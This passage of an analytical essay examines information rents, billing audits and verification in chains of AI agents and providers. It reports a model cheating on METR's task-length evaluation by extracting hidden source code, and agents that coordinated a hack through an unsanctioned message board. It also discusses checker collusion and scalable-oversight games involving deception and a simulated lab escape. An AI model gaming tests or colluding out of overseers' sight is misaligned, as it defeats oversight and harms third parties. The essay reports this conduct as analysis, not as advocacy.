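The customer has even less information when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that most major providers hide this text or show only a summary, but charge for all of it. The hidden text can make up most of the bill, because reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one (*CoIn*, 2025).

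A provider could invent some of these tokens, or it could tell the model to think in as many steps as possible so that it generates more. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) counts both as token inflation. In the second case the count on the bill is accurate, but the customer pays for unnecessary work. The paper also describes call inflation, in which a service that uses AI agents inflates the number of hidden calls behind an answer. Call inflation matters most in a chain, since the customer doesn't know how many AI agents took part.

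Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, estimate that under the weakest of the checks they studied, a dishonest provider could charge about $1,569 without detection when the honest bill would be $100. None of these papers shows that any provider has done this. A provider that lost its customers' trust might also lose far more than it gained by overcharging.

Inflated bills could compound even if the companies never exploited their private knowledge of their costs. Suppose three companies stand between the school and the computer that does the work, and each adds 50% to the bill it receives. Computing worth £100 then costs the school about £338. The markups compound only if each company charges in proportion to what it pays. Research on token billing has so far covered only a single provider billing a single customer, so nobody knows how common such chains of markups are.

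Changing what the customer pays for can remove some of these incentives. Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging per character. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it into tokens, so the provider would earn nothing extra by misreporting the division. The provider's profit would vary from token to token, since "ascus" would earn more than "Dam" for about the same computing, but they show how to set the price so that the average profit margin stays the same. But the customer can count only the characters she sees, so this does not solve the problem of hidden reasoning.

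They also mention a proposal by Saig and colleagues to pay for performance, which would discourage a provider from secretly using a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. In the simplest such scheme, the school would pay a fixed price for a satisfactory analysis of its invoices. The software company would then have no reason to inflate the number of tokens, but it could still earn a rent on its private costs, as the caterer did.

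## What cheap verification would remove in AI chains, and what it would leave

Paying for a satisfactory analysis works only if the school can tell whether the analysis is satisfactory. AI may make that easier, since one AI agent can check another's work in minutes. But rents that come from hidden costs compound even when the principal sees the output perfectly, so easier checks on output would not stop them. To reduce these rents, the principal has to check what the intermediaries pay or what the work costs the worker.

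### Checking payments and costs

In the earlier chain with two intermediaries who do none of the work, the worker's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the principal earns 1/48 on average.

Suppose the principal can check what the upper intermediary pays the lower one. She reimburses that payment and adds a 1% share of the profit, so the upper intermediary no longer gains by cutting the order. The chain now works like one with a single intermediary, and she earns about 1/24. If she can also check what the lower intermediary pays the worker, she earns about 1/12, the same as from a direct contract. The worker still earns a rent on his hidden cost. If she can check that cost too, she earns 1/6.

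The table gives average amounts in 384ths and ignores the 1% shares.

| What the principal can check | Principal | Upper intermediary | Lower intermediary | Worker | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 49 |
| Output and the upper payment | 16 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 36 |
| Output and both payments | 32 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Output, both payments and the worker's cost | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

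Each check is worth twice as much as the one before, so checking only part of the chain recovers little. Checking only the top payment gives the principal a seventh of what she would gain from checking all three. With ten intermediaries, checking the top five payments would leave her with less than 2% of what she could earn if nothing were hidden.

This can stop her from ever starting. If a 384th is worth £10 and each check costs £100, checking the upper payment alone adds only £80 to her earnings, less than the check costs, but all three checks together add £560 and cost £300.

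Everyone in the chain benefits from checks on the people above them. The lower intermediary's rent quadruples when the principal checks the upper payment, because larger orders reach him. The worker's rent rises from 1 to 16 when the principal checks both payments, and he loses it only when she checks his cost. He therefore has reason to help audit the intermediaries and to resist being audited himself.

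### Starting at the bottom of the chain

The value of each check doubles only if the principal starts checking at the top of the chain. If she and the upper intermediary can both see what the worker receives, she can cover that amount and give the upper intermediary 1% of the remaining profit. He then does best by offering the lower intermediary a smaller share of the same profit. The principal earns about 1/12 without knowing what passes between the two intermediaries.

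If everyone can see the worker's cost, no one has private information, and the principal earns 1/6 without checking any payments. But the result of the verification has to reach her. If only the lower intermediary sees the cost, he no longer has to pay the worker a rent, but he now has private information, and the principal earns only 1/24.

A cost check can be better for the principal than perfect checks on both payments, even if it sometimes fails. Suppose it reveals the worker's cost to everyone half the time and otherwise reveals nothing. The principal then earns 3/32 on average, compared with 1/12 from perfect payment checks. The cost check is better as long as it works more than about 43% of the time and nobody can influence when it fails.

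These figures assume that each hidden link halves the principal's earnings. When the work is worth much more than it could cost, each link takes a smaller share, so checking a link is worth less.

### What output checks are good for

Output checks can still help with problems the model leaves out. They can catch some of the errors behind control loss, and they reduce rents from hidden effort. In Holmstrom and Tirole's example, the employee's rent was £200 when his supervisor checked on him a third of the time. If an automated check caught him nine times out of ten, the rent would fall to about £11.

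Output checks can also reduce information rents indirectly, by making suppliers easier to replace. A school may stay with one caterer because it can't tell whether a stranger's food is any good. Suppose cheap tests let it take bids from several caterers, with independent costs between 0 and 1. With one caterer, the school earns about 0.08. If the caterers don't collude, it earns 0.19 with three bidders and 0.35 with ten, both more than the 0.17 it would earn from a single caterer whose cost it knew.

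A principal who can't check costs may do nearly as well as one who can, or better, by checking quality and letting suppliers compete, depending on how good the quality checks are.

### How far to trust an automated test

Software should be relatively easy to verify, because a computer can run a program and test the result. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies have used to compare their models. A model changes the code without seeing the tests, and it solves the problem if its change passes all of them. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers for each, and discarded the faulty ones.

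Many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct solutions for lacking a detail not specified in the problem, such as a particular function name. The share of faults in the whole set is probably lower, since OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model.

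OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, for a total of 1,430 reviews, and judged 249 tasks to be broken. A researcher who worked with AI agents and made the final decision found 200.

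The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. For a principal who pays by results, such a test partly hides output again. A test that is too strict leaves some honest workers unpaid, and they will want more money for taking that risk.

OpenAI also points out that such faults have become easier to find because better models can inspect the tests. But those models may also be better at getting around a test. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

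| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The largest is more than twenty times the smallest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. A principal who paid for every passed test would also have paid for attempts that passed by cheating.

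### Reviewers who run out of time

People can catch some of what the tests miss, but only if they have time to look. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. Engineers there submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes go into the product.

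By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The company kept up mainly by using automated reviews.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

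The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This could mean that the automated reviews were good enough, or that some of the damage had not yet been discovered. He and colleagues read it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures can miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

Review practice varies elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in projects from prominent AI developers and larger organisations, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage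 points lower. That gap disappeared when the study weighted contributors differently, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat its work.

### Checkers weaker than the AI agents they check

If people don't have time to review the work, AI agents will have to, and some may be less capable than the agents they check. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games in which one AI model tries to deceive another. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a program and the other has to spot it. They rated the models' general ability on the scale chess players use, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about ten games in eleven.

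A checker 400 points weaker than its opponent has an estimated success rate of 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory, 10.0% in a search for flawed code and 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about finding a liar. The estimate for judging a debate is 51.7%, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for splitting the job into steps. A trusted model can check one that is slightly more capable, which then checks the next, and so on. Each step is easier than a single large one, but every step has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply like the losses in Williamson's chain. The table applies the formula from Engels and colleagues to a gap of 400 points, assuming that skill at the game rises in step with general ability.

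| Checker's advantage over an equally capable opponent | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |

Extra steps make things worse when the game gives the checker no advantage. With an advantage, two steps are better than one but four are worse than two, so a chain of checks has its own efficient depth. The games are simple and the models are now old, so the measured success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The steps may also depend on one another in ways that the formula ignores.

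Adding checkers at the same step helps only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% still get past. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that, for this reason, using AI to check AI can create false confidence.

Checkers might also collude with the AI agents they check, as a bribed supervisor does in Tirole's model. AI agents can coordinate without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of another AI company. To prevent collusion with rewards, the owner would have to offer something the AI agents want, and may not know what that is.

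### Auditing what AI companies pay and charge

Payments may be the easiest thing to check in a chain of AI agents, because computers already record them. Catalini and colleagues expect the systems that settle payments between AI agents to also carry receipts showing what work an agent did and who approved it. If the receipts were complete, a customer could see every payment down to the worker, but not a kickback that two companies arranged outside those systems.

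A customer can sometimes estimate what an intermediary paid without seeing the payment. Some services, known as relays, pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. A relay has an incentive to use a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that this is hard to detect from the answers alone. But if a customer knows which model answered, how many tokens it used and its public price, she can estimate what the relay paid. She will overestimate if the relay gets a private discount.

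Researchers have made some progress on identifying which model a provider is serving. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged 78% of cases where the provider had switched to a different model, but only 8% where it had slightly changed the randomness of the same model's answers. The audit also flagged 61% of cases where the same model did a different amount of reasoning. Those are false alarms in a search for substitute models, but a customer might still want to know, since less reasoning costs the provider less. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test designed for relays and reports trials on 16 models from ten families.

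The number of tokens is harder to check when the provider hides the reasoning. Hoque and colleagues found ways to get inflated counts past three kinds of audit that relied on evidence the provider controlled. They concluded that customers need independent evidence, such as a record of the computation from secure hardware, a cryptographic proof of it, or the results of a third party repeating it.

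Even a perfect token count would not reveal the provider's cost or how many tokens the job needed. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* calls for auditors to judge whether the hidden tokens really contributed to the answer, which would come closer to checking the cost of the job.

Even a rough estimate could help. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* proposes estimating how long a model's reasoning should have been. If an auditor could establish that a job needs between 9,000 and 11,000 tokens, an AI agent could not claim 20,000, and could earn rent only from the uncertainty within that range. But the auditor must allow for honest variation, because the same question can lead to short or long reasoning.

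Repeating the job might be the best way to check its cost. Anyone with a copy of an AI agent can give it the same job again and count the tokens, whereas the school can't ask a caterer to cook yesterday's lunches again in the same kitchen with a different cook. Repeating one job in twenty would add about 5% to the computing bill. Running these repeats is easy for an owner who runs the whole chain, but much harder for a customer whose provider keeps its model secret.

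### The case that verification removes the limit on depth

The principal can remove the limit on depth without eliminating every rent. In the running example, she earns about 1/12 once she can check both payments, although the worker still earns his full rent. With twenty intermediaries and twenty visible payments, she would earn almost the same, less a small profit share for each intermediary and the cost of running them. Long chains are unprofitable in McAfee and McMillan's model because each extra tier adds a rent, and complete payment records would remove those added rents.

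This remedy suits AI agents better than it suits people, because an owner can record every allocation of computing time and every message, and an AI agent has no privacy rights that would prevent this. If the chain crosses several companies, a company that hides its payments adds at most one doubling to the virtual cost. Long chains could remain viable if few of their links were hidden.

The remaining rent, on the worker's own cost, is the same in a long chain as in a short one. Repeating jobs on a copy of the worker might reduce that rent too. Some work is also far easier to check than to produce. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which people can confirm without understanding how the machine found it. A principal who needs such work can buy it from any AI agent, even one she knows little about, and let suppliers compete on price.

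I expect this argument to hold best where one owner runs the whole chain, although information rents were least likely there to begin with. Its weakest point is collusion, because a 1% profit share gives an intermediary little reason to keep honest records.

### The case that the rent moves to whoever controls the checking

Suppose only one company can reveal the worker's cost. The principal earns 1/48 without its help and 1/6 with it, so she would pay a fee of up to 7/48 (56/384). If the company charges the full fee, total output is efficient and the chain can be any length, but the principal is no better off than without the company. The fee is eight times the 7/384 that the worker and both intermediaries together earned before.

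If the verifier charges per unit of output instead of a flat fee, it acts like another tier. It earns the most, 28/384, by charging 1/3 per unit. The principal then earns 19/384, more than the 8/384 she earned without checks but well below the 32/384 from a direct contract with a worker whose cost she can't see.

Catalini and colleagues predict a shift of this kind for the whole economy. As AI makes work cheaper to do, they argue, profits will go to whoever has what checking requires, such as reliable data on past outcomes or enough capital to insure the results. In their model, the cost of having a person verify a task is

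w · t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is how long it takes for the truth to come out, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years. Experience makes an expert faster, but also more expensive. If wages rise with S to the power of 1.5, someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much, and each check costs twice as much.

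They expect a few large firms to dominate because a firm that vouches for an AI agent's work must be able to pay when the work turns out badly. This could solve the problem of limited liability, since an insurer could pay the upfront fee for an intermediary that has no money. In the running example the fee was 1/12, and the payer lost all of it half the time. An insurer would accept that risk only if it could tell whether the intermediary had offered the worker sensible terms. Otherwise the insurer would take on the principal's hidden information problem.

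The prediction depends partly on how Catalini and colleagues define verification. They count a check as verification only until someone reduces it to a measurement. Once a program can do the check, they reclassify it as ordinary work, which AI makes cheap. Verification therefore stays scarce in their model almost by definition. Their paper does not measure how quickly checks move from one category to the other, which would be more informative.

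Competition could also keep the checker's rent down. If two companies can check the same cost equally well, neither can charge much more than the check costs. Catalini and colleagues make the related point that if anyone can download a model, outside researchers can test it without relying on the developer's word.

The developer of a closed model decides who gets the evidence. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company, under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published report. METR understood the approval to be a check for confidential information and says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR cautions the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.
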